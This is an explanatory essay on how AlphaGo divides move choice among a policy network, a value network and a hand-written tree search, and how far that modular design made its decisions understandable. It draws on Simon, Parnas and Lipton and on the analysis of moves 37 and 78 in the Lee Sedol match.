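# Can a Game-Playing AI's Intuition Be Divided into Understandable Parts? AlphaGo and the Value of Modular Design

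## Learned intuition in games and the case for dividing it

AlphaGo is a program that Google DeepMind, an artificial intelligence company in London, built to play the board game Go. In January 2016 DeepMind announced that AlphaGo had beaten Fan Hui, the European champion, five games to nil, the first time a program had beaten a professional on the full-sized board. Two months later AlphaGo beat Lee Sedol, one of the strongest players in the game's history. AlphaGo divides the work of choosing a move among three parts: a neural network that proposes moves, a second network that estimates who is winning, and a search procedure that people wrote by hand.

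That makes AlphaGo a good test case for the old engineering idea that a system made of parts with stated jobs should be easier to build and understand than one made in a single piece. But training produced two of AlphaGo's parts, and nobody wrote down how they reach their answers.

### The game and the size of its tree

In Go, two players, Black and White, take turns placing stones on the 361 points of a 19-by-19 grid. Stones never move once placed, but a player can capture an opposing stone or connected group by occupying every empty point next to it along the lines. Whoever controls more of the board at the end wins. Giving up stones in one place often helps a player gain more elsewhere, so the number of captures is a poor guide to who is ahead. In *Building AlphaGo from scratch*, a 2026 interview with Dwarkesh Patel, Eric Jang, a robotics researcher who rebuilt AlphaGo during a sabbatical,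 stresses that Go has no running score to learn from, so a move's worth is clear only when the game is over.

Go has no dice or hidden cards, so each position has an optimal value, which is the result if both sides play perfectly from there. In principle a program could find this value by working backwards from finished games, but there are far too many possible move sequences. In *Mastering the game of Go with deep neural networks and tree search*, the paper that introduced AlphaGo, Silver, Huang and colleagues (2016) estimate the number of sequences as bᵈ, where b is the number of legal moves in a position and d is the length of a game. For chess, b is about 35 and d about 80, which gives a number with 124 digits. For Go, b is about 250 and d about 150, which gives a number with 360 digits, compared with about 81 digits for the number of atoms in the observable universe.

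A program can cut this down in two ways. It can reduce the depth of the search by stopping after some number of moves and estimating the outcome from there. It can reduce the breadth by trying only the moves that look promising. If it tries five moves at each turn and looks ten turns ahead, it has 5¹⁰ lines of play to search, a little under ten million, which a computer can handle easily. But both methods rely on the program's judgement, and it will play badly if the winning move is not among the five or its estimate of the outcome is wrong.

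In AlphaGo those judgements come from neural networks. A neural network is a mathematical function with many adjustable numbers, called parameters. Training software repeatedly gives the network an example, compares its output with the desired one, and adjusts the parameters slightly to reduce the error. The *policy* gives each legal move a probability of being worth playing, and that probability before any search is the move's *prior*. The *value* estimates who will win from a given position. *Tree search* is a procedure, written by programmers, that uses both to guide which lines of play it tries. AlphaGo's version, Monte Carlo tree search, comes from earlier Go programs that judged a position by *rollouts*, which are fast simulated games played to the end.

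*Self-play* means training on games that the system plays against itself. *Elo* is a rating of playing strength. On the scale that Silver and colleagues use, a player rated 230 points above its opponent is expected to win 79 percent of their games.

### What Go players call intuition

Chess programs had workable position estimates decades before Go programs did, because chess pieces have rough standard values. A rook is worth five pawns and a knight three. Deep Blue, the IBM machine that beat Garry Kasparov in 1997, refined this approach to include more than 8,000 factors. Michael Nielsen describes one of them in *Is AlphaGo Really Such a Big Deal?* (2016). A pawn standing in front of its own rook reduces the rook's value, but the reduction is smaller if the pawn can get out of the way by capturing something. This factor is easy to understand because someone who knew chess included it for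 a reason they could explain.

Decades of effort produced nothing comparable for Go. Strong players judge positions by qualities such as "good shape", which they can recognize reliably but cannot turn into a formula. Demis Hassabis, DeepMind's chief executive, wrote in the company's announcement, *AlphaGo* (2016), that people play the game "primarily through intuition and feel". *Michael Redmond on Intuition*, a listener's transcript, records how Redmond, a professional of the highest rank who commented on the Lee Sedol match, changed his view of intuition. As a young player he thought it was a kind of inspiration. Later it seemed to him more like half-remembered experience, something players know although "we don't really know why we know it".

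Position judgement fits that description well. Good players stop a game dozens of moves early, sometimes a hundred, because both can tell at a glance how it will end. Jang describes this judgement as a compressed version of a huge number of possible continuations, and takes it as the hint that made AlphaGo feasible. Jang reasons that if a brain can do this in a few seconds, some function from board to forecast must exist, and perhaps a network can learn it.

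Nielsen was making a fairly specific claim when he wrote that AlphaGo's developers had found a way of "bottling something very like that intuitive sense". Deep Blue searched for the best result under a function that mostly encoded what chess players already knew. AlphaGo also searches, but its function came from training, through billions of tiny automatic adjustments. *Learned intuition* here means a judgement that a trained network produces in one pass, without stated reasons.

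The network resembles a professional player in function, since both can judge a position quickly and well without explaining why. They need not reach that judgment in the same way, and Nielsen does not argue that they do. He also warns against treating "intuition" as a single thing, because people use the word for many mental activities and success with one kind is weak evidence about the others. Nielsen adds that no one really understood why such networks become good. Researchers had already shown that changes to a picture too small for a person to notice could make an excellent image classifier give the wrong answer.

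AlphaGo could judge positions in Go, a game where no one could write down the rules of judgement, but people could not read its judgement as they could Deep Blue's. Dividing AlphaGo's intuition into parts is an attempt to recover some of that readability.

### The argument, and where it comes from

Stated as steps, it runs roughly as follows.

1. "Play Go well" is too large a problem to learn or to inspect all at once, but it contains smaller questions that a person can state in a sentence: which moves deserve attention, and who is winning?
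2. Each question can have its own training signal and its own test. Developers can check the policy against moves that experts chose, and the value against who went on to win.
3. When the whole system fails, they can look for the faulty part. Perhaps the policy gave the right move almost no probability, perhaps the value misjudged the position that followed, or perhaps the search stopped too soon.
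4. Researchers who can train, test and repair a system in this way will build a better one, and will also understand it better.

The rival approach is *end-to-end training*, in which developers train a whole system on the final objective without specifying separate parts. This avoids the risk of choosing the wrong parts, but developers give up everything in steps 2 and 3.

Most of the case for modular design is decades older than AlphaGo. In *The Architecture of Complexity*, Herbert Simon (1962) describes two watchmakers whose watches have a thousand pieces each. Tempus builds each watch in a single run, and an unfinished watch falls apart whenever the telephone interrupts. Hora builds stable units of about ten pieces, then joins ten units into a larger one, so each call undoes little work. If the chance of an interruption is one in a hundred for each piece added, Tempus needs about four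 thousand times as long per watch as Hora.

Simon's other example is closer to learning. A safe has ten dials with a hundred settings each. A burglar who can test only complete combinations would have to try, on average, half of the 100¹⁰ possibilities, or fifty billion billion. If the safe is defective and each dial clicks at its correct setting, the burglar needs about five hundred trials. Having separate dials helps only if they click. Similarly, step 1 achieves little without step 2. The quality of the signal also matters. An expert's move is usually sensible but not always the best, so training a policy to match experts is like opening a safe whose dials click near the right setting.

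A property Simon calls *near-decomposability* makes such a division possible. In a nearly decomposable system, the links within parts are strong and the links between parts are weak, though not zero. Each part behaves almost independently of the rest over a short time, and over a long time depends on the others only in aggregate. Simon's example is a building with thick walls between its rooms and thin partitions inside them. Temperatures even out within each room in hours and across the building in days, so one thermometer per room is soon enough to describe the temperature throughout the building.

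Policy and value are less clearly separate than their names suggest. Silver and colleagues define the value of a position s relative to a policy p, or way of playing, as vᵖ(s) = E(z | s, p). This is the expected result z, +1 for a win and −1 for a loss, when both sides choose their moves from p starting at s. Changing the policy therefore changes the correct value. Policy and value are linked by definition, and only experiments can show whether the link is weak enough to ignore.

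Simon also thought that near-decomposability explains much of what people understand. Complex systems without it may "escape our observation and our understanding", since following them would mean tracking every interaction at once. Simon did not settle whether people understand the world because it comes in parts or see parts because they miss everything else. The same doubt applies to any claim to have found neat components in a trained network.

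In *On the Criteria To Be Used in Decomposing Systems into Modules*, the software engineer David Parnas (1972) asked where to divide a program, a question that advocates of modular programming had mostly skipped. Parnas lists the familiar benefits of modules: separate teams can work with little communication, they can change one module without changing the others, and a reader can study the system one module at a time. A textbook that Parnas quotes adds that programmers can test modules independently and trace errors to a particular module. Yet the programs cited as problem cases were often already highly modular.

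Parnas compared two designs for a small program that takes lines of text, rotates each line word by word, and prints all the rotations in alphabetical order. The obvious design makes each processing step a module. Every module then depends on how the lines are stored in memory, so changing that format means changing all of them. A reader must also know something about the other three modules to understand the output module, so the system in effect makes sense "only as a whole". In the alternative design, each module hides one decision that might change, so a new storage format affects only one module. Parnas calls it a "subjective judgment" that this design is easier to understand, and the paper contains no experiment on readers. The claim that it is easier to change is much firmer, because anyone can count the modules that a change affects.

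By this standard AlphaGo seems well divided. The policy network passes the search a list of probabilities and the value network passes it one number, so an engineer can swap in another value network without rewriting the search. But Parnas also observes that his two designs might produce identical running code and differ only in the representations people use to change, document and understand the program. This complicates the analogy, because a trained network has no such second representation, only the parameters that run and a description of its job. Parnas's modules hide decisions that a programmer made and could explain, whereas the contents of a value network come from training rather than from anyone's decisions.

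### Role, combination and mechanism

People mean three things by understanding a system like this. The *role* of a part is what its designers intend it to compute. The *combination* is how the parts' outputs together produce a move. The *mechanism* is how a part computes its answer internally.

Suppose AlphaGo's value output gives Black a 70 percent chance in some position and the program then plays a move that surprises everyone. An observer who knows the role of that output can interpret 70 percent as Black's estimated chance of winning, not the size of the win. An observer who also knows how the search combines the outputs can trace how it weighed that forecast against others and why it came to favour the move. But neither observer can tell which features of the stones produced 70 percent rather than 40. Answering that requires understanding the mechanism inside the value part, which dividing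 the system into policy and value does not reveal.

In *The Mythos of Model Interpretability*, the computer scientist Zachary Lipton (2016) complained that researchers called models interpretable without saying what they meant, and drew a related set of distinctions. *Simulatability*, the strictest, requires that a person could take the input and the parameters and work through every calculation in reasonable time. *Decomposability* requires that each input, parameter and calculation has an intuitive explanation, such as "all patients with diastolic blood pressure over 150" for a node in a decision tree. *Algorithmic transparency* concerns the training procedure, for example whether one can prove that it settles on a unique solution. *Interpretable ML Under the Microscope* (2026) still sorts models by these terms, and counts a decision tree as simulatable only if its depth is limited.

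Lipton wrote about supervised learning and set aside game-playing systems like AlphaGo, so applying the scheme here stretches it a little. AlphaGo plainly fails simulatability. It divides into a policy, a value and a search, but Lipton's notion of decomposability extends to single parameters, and by that test AlphaGo is decomposable only at the first level. Algorithmic transparency differs between the search and the networks. Monte Carlo tree search is guaranteed to converge on perfect play if it runs for long enough, though this guarantee has limited practical use. No one can offer a similar guarantee for the training of deep networks.

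Lipton also warns about labels. In a linear model, the weight on "vaccinated" seems to show how vaccination relates to flu risk, but its sign can flip depending on whether the model also includes old age or weak immunity. The meaning of a part can depend on what surrounds it, even when the part is a single number with a plain English name, and the same caution applies to a part named "who is winning".

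### The sceptics

The physicist Steve Hsu (2020), in *David Silver on AlphaGo and AlphaZero (AI podcast)*, says that even with complete access to AlphaGo's internals, people "still don't know how it plays Go". The program can be written out in full, but it has millions of parameters, and Hsu thinks "an irreducible complexity" makes a deep network, like a brain, hard to understand even when every detail is available. AI researchers had broadly agreed that a program able to beat every human at Go would have to understand the game and develop an intuition for it. Such programs now exist, but Hsu thinks their understanding and intuition remain hidden in the network, perhaps spread throughout it, and may stay that way.

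This seems a fair report on mechanism in 2020. But "irreducible" is a stronger claim, and Hsu's short post gives no argument for it. Simon had already explained that for a structure to be irreducible, it would need to have no redundancy. Such a structure is its own simplest description, so one can exhibit it but not summarise it. We can find out whether a Go network is like that by looking for shorter descriptions, which its millions of parameters do not rule out.

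Daniel Filan (2021), in *Challenge*, turned the doubt into a task, which was to understand everything that the best Go program has learned about Go. Filan was motivated by AI safety and held that people should understand the computation inside advanced networks before relying on them. The program to be understood was KataGo, then the strongest available to the public, and the understanding had to keep up as programs improved. Filan named two signs of success. People should be able to predict how the program would respond to an unfamiliar strategy, such as an opponent copying its every move, without running it. They should also be able to write a new program that plays just as it does without copying its parameters.

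A division into policy and value does not come close to passing either test, and Filan's readers doubted that anything could. Richard Ngo objected in the comments that too much depended on the word "know", and compared the project to converting an athlete's ingrained instincts into a list of propositions. Filan agreed that the list would have to cover the instincts, said it could include entries as simple as "it's a good idea to do x in case y", and expected the work to take at least ten person-years. Another commenter, Nisan, proposed a weaker goal, a system that correctly explains any move or position on request, since no one could hold all of the program's knowledge in mind at once.

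Donald Hobson raised a more fundamental objection in the same thread. Brute-force search is easy to understand and write, but its programmer still cannot say which move it will make without doing the computation. It therefore fails Filan's first test even though its mechanism is fully visible. Hobson had a similar worry about the second test. Another network of AlphaGo's kind, trained from a different random starting point, will play about as well but choose different moves in many positions. Some differences between the programs' play are therefore accidents of training, with no underlying reason to discover. Filan replied by relaxing the standard to accept an inexact account of how the program would respond, provided it "captured all the relevant details".

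## AlphaGo in 2016: separate networks for choosing moves and judging positions

Silver and colleagues described AlphaGo in enough detail that a reader can follow one of its decisions by hand, up to the point where a network returns a number. They trained four main functions in turn: a policy network that imitates strong human players, a copy of it that improves through self-play, a small, fast policy for rollouts, and a value network. Each had its own training data and its own measure of error. The search procedure uses all of them to choose moves except the self-play policy, even though that is the strongest of the three policies when each plays without search.

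### Predicting expert moves

The first policy network learned from people. KGS, an online Go server, supplied 29.4 million positions from 160,000 games by players in its top ranks, 6 to 9 dan. DeepMind held back a million positions for testing and trained on the rest. For each position s, the training software took the move a that the human had played and changed the network's parameters, σ, according to

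Δσ ∝ ∂ log p(a | s; σ) / ∂σ

where p(a | s; σ) is the probability the network gives to that move. In words, the software nudges every parameter in the direction that makes the expert's move more probable. The logarithm makes proportional gains count equally, so raising a move from 1 percent to 2 percent is worth as much as raising it from 40 percent to 80. Winning appears nowhere in the formula. If the expert blundered, the network learned to expect the blunder.

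Jang's argument from the speed of human judgement also applies to choosing moves. Grosse and Ba, in *CSC421/2516 Lecture 22*, credit a version of it to Ilya Sutskever, one of AlphaGo's developers: experts spot good moves in half a second, too little time for complicated reasoning, so a network of the kind that classifies images should be able to find them in one pass. AlphaGo's policy network is of this kind and has 13 layers. Each layer applies the same small pattern detectors, or filters, at every point of the board, and later layers combine the results of earlier ones.

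People chose the policy network's input, a stack of 48 board-sized grids that describe more than the positions of the stones. Most restate the rules in a convenient form, such as how many empty points adjoin each group or how many stones a move would capture. Two show whether a ladder works. A ladder is a zigzag chase whose outcome a short calculation can settle. These additions made little difference to the network's predictions but a large difference to the full program's play. The network that DeepMind used in matches predicted 55.4 percent of the experts' moves, and a version that received only the stones and how recently each was played predicted 54.7 percent. With the second version, the full program won only 34 percent of its games against the program with the first.

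The paper's headline accuracy is 57.0 percent, compared with 44.4 percent for the best result from any other group. DeepMind achieved it with a larger network than the one used in matches, averaging its predictions over all eight rotations and reflections of the board. The larger network beat the match network in 69 percent of games when each chose moves on its own, but in only 5 percent when each was used inside the search. Each of its evaluations took 55 milliseconds instead of 5, so the search could examine far fewer positions in the same time. Developers can test a policy separately, as the argument for modular design promises, but this test measures only accuracy, and speed also matters in the search.

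Rollouts need a much faster way to choose moves, because each one plays out a whole game. The rollout policy has the same objective as the policy network but no layers, and it learned from 8 million positions from another server, Tygem. It adds up weights for about 110,000 simple features, such as whether a move saves stones from capture or fits a particular three-by-three pattern, and converts the totals into probabilities. It picks a move in 2 microseconds, compared with 3 milliseconds for the policy network, and predicts 24.2 percent of expert moves. It is the easiest of AlphaGo's learned parts to understand, because each weight belongs to a feature that someone could draw or name, but it is by far the worst at predicting strong players' moves.

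### Training a policy to win

Imitation is only a substitute for the real goal. To train for winning, DeepMind copied the policy network and had the copy play against randomly chosen earlier versions of itself. Varying the opponents keeps the network from settling on tricks that work only against its latest version. The copy's parameters, ρ, start out equal to σ. After each game, the software goes back over the moves and changes the parameters according to

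Δρ ∝ z · ∂ log p(aₜ | sₜ; ρ) / ∂ρ

where aₜ is the move the network played at turn t and z is the result, +1 for a win and −1 for a loss. This is the first formula multiplied by the result. After a win, the software treats the network's own moves as if an expert had played them, and after a loss it makes them less likely. Every move in a game gets the same credit, so a blunder in a won game becomes more probable. The method works because blunders turn up more often in lost games, and over 1.28 million games that difference adds up.

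Training took a day on 50 graphics processors. The new network won more than 80 percent of its games against the original. Without any search, it won 85 percent of its games against Pachi, a strong open-source program that simulated 100,000 games before each move. The best earlier network trained only on human moves had won 11 percent against Pachi. *AlphaGo tutorial slides*, a summary of the system for students, rated the self-play network alone at about 3 amateur dan.

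AlphaGo played worse when DeepMind gave its search this stronger policy. Silver and colleagues write that this is "presumably" because people choose a diverse set of promising moves, whereas training for wins concentrates probability on the single best one. The paper contains no experiment that isolates this cause. A commenter in *Is AlphaGo actually a consequentialist utility maximizer*, a forum discussion of the paper, gives a plausible reason why diversity should help. A network may be able to recognize a kind of move that usually fails but is occasionally very good, without being able to tell which instances work. Such moves are well worth searching, even though it would be wrong to play them without a search.

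So neither training objective matches the policy's role in the search, which is to decide which moves to explore. Predicting an expert's move worked better as a substitute. People can easily confuse these roles, as the forum discussion also shows. The opening poster wrote that the human-trained network learns to imitate the self-play network, and another participant pointed out that it learns only from human games.

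### Training the value network

The optimal value v*(s) is out of reach for most Go positions, so the value network estimates something easier, the average result when the self-play policy p plays both sides from s:

v(s; θ) ≈ vᵖ(s) ≈ v*(s)

The software trains the network's parameters, θ, on pairs of a position and a final result, using

Δθ ∝ (z − v(s; θ)) · ∂v(s; θ) / ∂θ

Each training step moves the network's forecast for a position, v, toward the game's result, z, and moves it further when the error is larger. Repeating the step reduces the *mean squared error*, the average of (z − v)². The forecast lies between −1 and +1, and (v + 1)/2 converts it to a chance of winning, so +0.4 means a 70 percent chance.

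The two approximation signs represent two different sources of error. Suppose White has one winning move in some position, and the self-play policy almost never finds it. Nearly all the training games from there end in a win for Black. A forecast of +0.9 for Black is then accurate for those games, even though White can win with the right move. The test positions come from games by the same policy, so test error measures only the first approximation and cannot reveal this mistake. The search may still find the winning move and correct the forecast, but this is easier if the policy gives that move a high probability.

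White gets extra points, called *komi*, for moving second. The value network was trained only on games with a komi of 7.5, so its estimates of who is winning assume that figure. DeepMind therefore had to keep komi at 7.5 and use non-standard handicap rules to test AlphaGo in handicap games.

The value network also had some influence on the policy network's training. DeepMind ran the whole training sequence twice, and on the second run the self-play formula used z − v(s) in place of z. A win from a position that the value network already rated as won then changed the policy very little, while a win from a poor position changed it a lot. The paper reports a small gain in performance. In Simon's terms, a nearly decomposable system can have links like this between its parts, provided they stay weak.

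The value network was worth training because the alternative, playing out many simulated games from each position, is slow. Silver and colleagues compared its forecasts on positions from expert games with the average result of 100 such rollouts. The network was consistently more accurate than rollouts by the fast policy, and nearly as accurate as rollouts by the self-play policy while using 15,000 times less computation.

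### A fault in one part and its repair

DeepMind's first attempt at a value network, trained on complete human games from KGS, failed because the network *overfitted*. It memorised its training examples instead of learning something that applied to new ones. Its error fell to 0.19 on the training positions but never went below 0.37 on the test positions.

The problem arose because a game of 200 moves supplies about 200 positions, each differing from the last by a single stone, and all of them are labeled with the same result. A network can therefore reduce its training error by memorizing which game a position belongs to and who won. The policy network did not have the same problem when trained on the same games, because its target, the next move, changes at every turn.

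The repair was to take only one position from each game, which meant finding 30 million games. No collection of human games was nearly that large, so DeepMind generated them:

1. The software picks a random turn between 1 and 450, and the human-trained policy plays both sides until just before it.
2. The software plays one legal move completely at random.
3. The self-play policy finishes the game for both sides.
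4. The software records the position just after the random move, together with the final result, and throws the rest away.

The first two steps make the positions varied, and the third makes the game's result a fair sample of what the value network is supposed to predict. After the network had trained on these positions for a week, its error was 0.226 on the training set and 0.234 on the test set.

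The gap between training and test error shrank from 0.18 to 0.008. This is better evidence of improvement than the fall from 0.37 to 0.234, because the first of those figures comes from human games and the second from self-play. It is less clear what the errors mean for winning chances. On the Computer-go mailing list, where Go programmers discussed the paper when it came out, Detlef Schmicker calculated that a typical error of √0.37, or about 0.6, would put the eventual winner's chances near 70 percent in an ordinary position. Schmicker thought this suspiciously confident for games between strong players. Others proposed different scales, and the discussion ended without agreement.

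This episode is the paper's best evidence for the claim that a divided system is easier to debug. If DeepMind had measured only how often the whole program won, an overfitted value network would have shown up as somewhat weaker play, which the policy, the rollouts or the search could equally have caused. Because DeepMind measured the value network's error separately, it could see the overfitting before connecting the network to a search. It fixed the problem by changing the network's training data, without changing the search procedure.

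But the remedy depended on the other parts, because it needed two finished policies to play the games, and the quality of the result depended on the quality of the self-play policy. Petr Baudis, who co-wrote Pachi, observed on the mailing list that the self-play policy seemed to serve only to train the value network, and wondered whether programmers without Google's computers could do without it. Silver and colleagues had found that a value network based on the self-play policy's games worked better in AlphaGo than one based on the human-trained policy's games.

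### How the search joins the parts

The search builds a tree in which each node is a position and each branch is a move. For every move a from a position s, it stores three numbers. P is the prior from the policy network, N is the number of times the search has gone through the move, and Q is the average evaluation from those visits. A *simulation* is one trip down the tree and back, and AlphaGo runs a great many before each move.

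The trip starts at the current position. At each node the search takes the move with the highest Q + u, where

u = c · P · √(total visits) / (1 + N)

The total covers all moves from that node, and c is a constant that DeepMind set to 5. Q is higher for moves that have done well so far. The bonus u is larger for moves that the policy gives a high probability and that the search has seldom tried. Each visit to a move increases its N and shrinks its bonus, while visits to other moves slowly increase that bonus. With enough visits, the evaluations outweigh the prior.

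Each simulation eventually reaches the edge of the search tree. Once the search has gone through a move at the edge more than about 40 times, it adds the resulting position to the tree and uses the policy network to compute prior probabilities for the moves available there. The network is slow compared with the rest of the search, so a faster pattern-based policy, similar to the rollout policy, supplies temporary priors until the network's are ready. One policy can replace the other in the middle of a search because both produce a list of move probabilities. This fits Parnas's idea of a well-placed boundary between modules.

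AlphaGo evaluates the position at the edge in two ways. The value network gives a forecast v, and the rollout policy plays one fast game to the end, with result z. The search combines them as

V = (1 − λ)v + λz

with λ = 0.5, so that each counts for half. If the value network gives +0.3 and the rollout ends in a loss, V is 0.15 − 0.5, or −0.35. A single rollout is a crude signal, since it can only be +1 or −1, but its average over many visits becomes informative. The two methods also err differently. The value network approximates the results of strong play, while rollouts give exact scores for games that weak players finished.

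In the last stage, *backup*, the search returns to the top, adding a visit to each move it passed through and folding the new evaluation into each Q. The working program does this with two sets of totals for every move, one for the value network and one for rollouts:

Q = (1 − λ) · (average value forecast) + λ · (average rollout result)

DeepMind needed two sets because forecasts and rollouts finish at different times on different hardware. As a useful side effect, anyone can later see how each method evaluated a move.

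When time runs out, AlphaGo plays the move with the most visits. The visit count is less sensitive to outliers than Q, the estimate of how good a move is, because a move with few visits can have a high Q by luck. If the most visited move and the move with the highest Q differ, AlphaGo searches for longer. It resigns when its best Q falls below −0.8, which is a 10 percent chance of winning.

The policy network narrowed AlphaGo's search and the value network cut it short, so AlphaGo needed to evaluate relatively few positions. It evaluated thousands of times fewer against Fan Hui than Deep Blue had against Kasparov. Even the version that ran on a single machine won 494 of 495 games against other Go programs. Magnus Persson, another programmer on the mailing list, was struck that AlphaGo combined three different sources of playing strength, each of which could have made a strong program alone.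 He thought programmers too often polish one module when the search needs a new one. DeepMind tested AlphaGo with parts switched off and found that it played best with all three.

### One choice worked through

Suppose the search has made 100 visits from the current position and is comparing two moves. The policy network gives move A a high probability, and the search has visited it 60 times, with middling results. Experts would rarely play move B, but its first few evaluations were good.

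| | Prior P | Visits N | Average Q | Bonus u | Q + u |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Move A | 0.40 | 60 | 0.10 | 0.33 | 0.43 |
| Move B | 0.02 | 4 | 0.35 | 0.20 | 0.55 |

The square root of 100 is 10, so A's bonus is 5 × 0.40 × 10 / 61, or about 0.33. B's is 5 × 0.02 × 10 / 5, or 0.20. B has the higher total, so the search tries B next unless another move has a higher total still.

Three quarters of A's score is the bonus, which is still that large after 60 visits only because A's prior is large. Most of B's score comes from evaluations. Although the policy network rated A twenty times as likely as B, a few good evaluations were enough to make the search choose B for one simulation.

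But B has only four visits, so one more rollout could erase its lead. Its Q of 0.35 might come from a value forecast of +0.20 and three wins in four rollouts. If the next rollout is a loss, the rollout average drops from 0.50 to 0.20, Q drops to 0.20, and B's total falls to about 0.37, which puts A ahead again. If the rollout is a win, B's total rises to about 0.57 and the search continues with B. If time ran out at this point, A would still have the most visits but B would have the higher Q, so AlphaGo would extend the search.

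The prior matters most before a move has had any visits. At 100 total visits, an untried move with a prior of 0.02 has a bonus of 5 × 0.02 × 10 / 1, or 1.0, which is easily enough for the search to try it. With a prior of 0.001, the bonus would be 0.05. Unless the other moves started to look bad, the search would pass over such a move for a long time, and the value network would not evaluate the position after it. A good move can therefore go unplayed because of the policy alone, even when the value network would have rated it correctly. Someone with access to the stored numbers could trace a missed move to the policy if it had a tiny prior and no visits, or to the evaluations if it had many visits and a low Q.

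### One decision, shown part by part

Silver and colleagues published this kind of record for a real decision. AlphaGo was playing Black in one of five informal games against Fan Hui, which it won three to two in the same week as the formal match. Their figure shows the same board six times:

- the value network's forecast for the position after each possible move, before any search;
- Q for each move after the search, counting only value forecasts;
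- Q for each move after the search, counting only rollouts;
- the policy network's probability for each move;
- the share of simulations that began with each move;
- the line of play that the search visited most, which is what AlphaGo expected to happen next.

In each of the first five diagrams, a circle marks the highest number. A forum commenter reads the policy's probability for the move AlphaGo chose as 35 percent. An even spread over the 361 points would have given that move less than 0.3 percent.

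Comparing the boards is more informative than reading any one alone. The first two use the same value network, so any difference between them comes from looking ahead. Where the second and third differ, the value network and the rollouts rate a move differently, and a reader can see which rating the final Q is closer to. Comparing the policy's probabilities with the share of simulations shows whether the search kept the policy's first choice or favored another move. The last board includes the reply AlphaGo predicted from Fan Hui. He played a different move, but in commentary after the game he preferred the predicted one.

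All of this explains how the parts combined to reach a decision, even though no one had designed the program to explain itself. It only partly explains why one move has a higher forecast than its neighbour. After the search, a move's average breaks down into the positions that the search reached through it, each with its own forecast. A rollout average breaks down into simulated games, which one could in principle replay. But a forecast at the edge of the tree breaks down only into the network's internal arithmetic. The value network resembles the policy network, whose match version has about 3.9 million weights, going by the layer sizes in the paper. Deep Blue's 8,000 factors were already a lot to read, though a person had given each one a meaning.

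Rotating the board by 90 degrees changes nothing in Go, but it slightly changes the networks' outputs. This is why averaging over eight orientations raised the larger policy network's accuracy from 55.9 to 57.0 percent. During a search, AlphaGo picks an orientation at random for each evaluation and lets the differences average out. A small part of any single forecast therefore depends on the board's orientation, which cannot be a reason for the forecast in the ordinary sense.

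AlphaGo is hard to check because the workings of each network are obscure, and this would be true even if there were only one network. People can check how the networks interact, because the interaction runs through a written procedure and a handful of stored numbers. *Nature*'s editors nevertheless blamed the interaction in an editorial published with the paper. In a passage quoted by Reason, they wrote that the interplay of the networks means "a human can hardly check its working". They also called AlphaGo's moves "invariably correct", although it had lost two games to Fan Hui.

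Go players would want a different kind of explanation. Robert Jasiek, who writes books on Go theory, told the mailing list that strong programs gave no reasoning about tactics, strategy or position that fitted the way people think. Jasiek expected that providing it would require separate work to build human descriptions of the game into the program. Another programmer was surprised that the paper had nothing on dividing a position into local fights, such as races between two groups to capture each other, and asked whether the networks had learned to do this by themselves. People usually explain a position this way, one region at a time. Readers cannot tell from the figure whether the networks do the same, because every number in it is a judgement on the whole board.

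## AlphaGo against Lee Sedol: what the separate outputs explained about two moves

Silver and colleagues chose the Fan Hui position in their figure, but they could not choose the moves that needed explaining in the match against Lee Sedol, played from 9 to 15 March 2016. Two moves astonished the professionals watching, and both times DeepMind's team looked through AlphaGo's numbers for an explanation. AlphaGo played the first, move 37 of game 2, and won that game. Lee played the second, move 78 of game 4, and AlphaGo replied with a mistake and lost.

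The team had reason to expect a loss of that kind. Fan Hui, an adviser to DeepMind, found what he called a "big weakness" in practice games before the match. In Coconote's *Exploring Go, AI, and AlphaGo's Impact*, a machine-made transcript of the 2017 documentary about the match, a team member says the program handled most positions extremely well but had "tricky lumps of knowledge" that it handled very badly. It might rate a group of stones as alive, meaning safe from capture, when the group was dead. The team called these errors delusions. They could not predict which positions would cause them, and they went to Seoul without a full fix.

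David Silver, who led the research, said in a 2020 interview (Lex Fridman Podcast, *David Silver*) that these delusions came up in about one game in five and lasted for tens of moves. Just before the match, everyone on the team held up fingers to show how many games they thought AlphaGo would win. Silver predicted four, based on that rate.

### Move 37

Move 37 was a shoulder hit, a stone placed diagonally against an opposing one to press it towards the edge. Players learn to play shoulder hits on the third or fourth line, but AlphaGo played this one on the fifth. One commentator thought it was a mistake, and Silver remembers people wondering whether the operator had put the stone in the wrong place. Lee thought for more than twelve minutes before replying.

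A team member in the film describes having "a poke around in AlphaGo" and finding a probability of 1 in 10,000 that a human would play the move. Google, DeepMind's parent company, gave the same figure in a post after the match. The figure is almost certainly the policy network's prior, which is a forecast of what people would play. It was a good forecast, since professionals said almost unanimously that no human would have played there. On its current AlphaGo page, DeepMind writes only that the move "had a 1 in 10,000 chance of being used". Because the phrase "by a human" is missing, readers can easily mistake the figure for the probability that AlphaGo would choose the move.

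The search formula shows how a move with such a small prior can still come out on top. Suppose a conventional move has taken nearly all the visits so far and has a Q of 0.20, a 60 percent chance of winning. Suppose also that an untried move starts with a Q of zero. With the constant from the 2016 paper, the bonus for an untried move with a prior of 0.0001 is

u = 5 × 0.0001 × √(total visits)

which passes 0.20 at about 160,000 visits. The search then tries the unlikely move for the first time. If the value network and the rollouts rate the positions that follow at 0.40 on average, or 70 percent, the move's own Q keeps the search coming back. After roughly another 160,000 visits it has overtaken its rival, and by then its bonus is practically zero.

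So the team could conclude that move 37 came from AlphaGo's evaluations and not from its model of human play. Nobody could have told from the move alone whether AlphaGo had learned the idea from the human games in its training data, but the move's tiny prior probability makes it very unlikely that it had.

Neither the film nor Google's post gives move 37's Q or visit count, or reports whether the value network or the rollouts favoured it, although the 2016 design kept separate totals for the two. No stored number could explain why the positions after move 37 looked good. A Go player in the film says the stone made all of Black's earlier stones work together. This may well be why the move is strong, but nothing in the published figures connects it to what the value network computed. Hassabis (2026), in *From games to biology and beyond*, calls move 37 a "single creative play". The prior supports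 that description only by showing that the move departed from human habits.

### Game 4, as the team reported it

Three days later AlphaGo was again playing Black and seemed to be winning when Lee played move 78, a wedge between black stones in the middle of the board. The earliest account of what happened inside the program is a series of tweets Hassabis sent that day. The first, quoted in Hall's *Lee Sedol scores his first win against Google DeepMind's AlphaGo*, said that AlphaGo "got confused on move 87". A second said that the mistake was at move 79 and that AlphaGo only realised it around move 87. In a third, which appears in NPR's *After three losses master go player scores a win against computer* (2016), Hassabis explained that by "thought" and "realisation" he meant only the output of the value network, which "was around 70% at move 79 and then dived on move 87".

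The third tweet replaces two words about a mind with the output of one part, which makes the claim much more precise. It also shows that this output can mislead about when a mistake happened. AlphaGo played both move 79 and move 87, so it had made four moves, 79 to 85, before the forecast collapsed. Someone who relied on the forecast alone would have looked for the mistake at move 87, where Hassabis first placed it.

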